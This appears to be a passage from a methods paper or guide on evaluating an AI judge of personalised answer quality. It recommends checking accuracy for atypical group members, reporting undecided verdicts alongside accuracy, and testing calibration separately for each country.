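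Comparing the judge's accuracy for typical and atypical members of a group can also reveal homogenization that average accuracy would conceal. The judge that picks B for every Korean in the toy calculation is right 72% of the time, but it is wrong about everyone for whom A is better. To detect this, the developer needs people from each group who have said which answer serves them, along with a measure of how far each person's values are from the group's average. Some difference in accuracy is unavoidable for a judge that starts from averages, but it should narrow quickly as people say more, as it does in the calculation above. If the difference stays wide after several clear statements, the judge is not using those statements.

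Finally, the developer should check how often the judge says it is uncertain. One simple test is to delete the sentence that settles the matter in a conversation and see whether the judge becomes less confident. Dong and colleagues did something similar when they reduced personas to a person's religion. The developer should report the share of "undecided" verdicts together with the accuracy of the rest, since a judge could avoid every mistake by never deciding anything. The developer should also check whether the judge's probabilities are calibrated. Of all the cases in which it gives answer A a 70% chance of serving the user better, about 70% of the users should agree. These figures should be reported separately for each country, because a judge could be well calibrated overall while being overconfident about Koreans and underconfident about Canadians.
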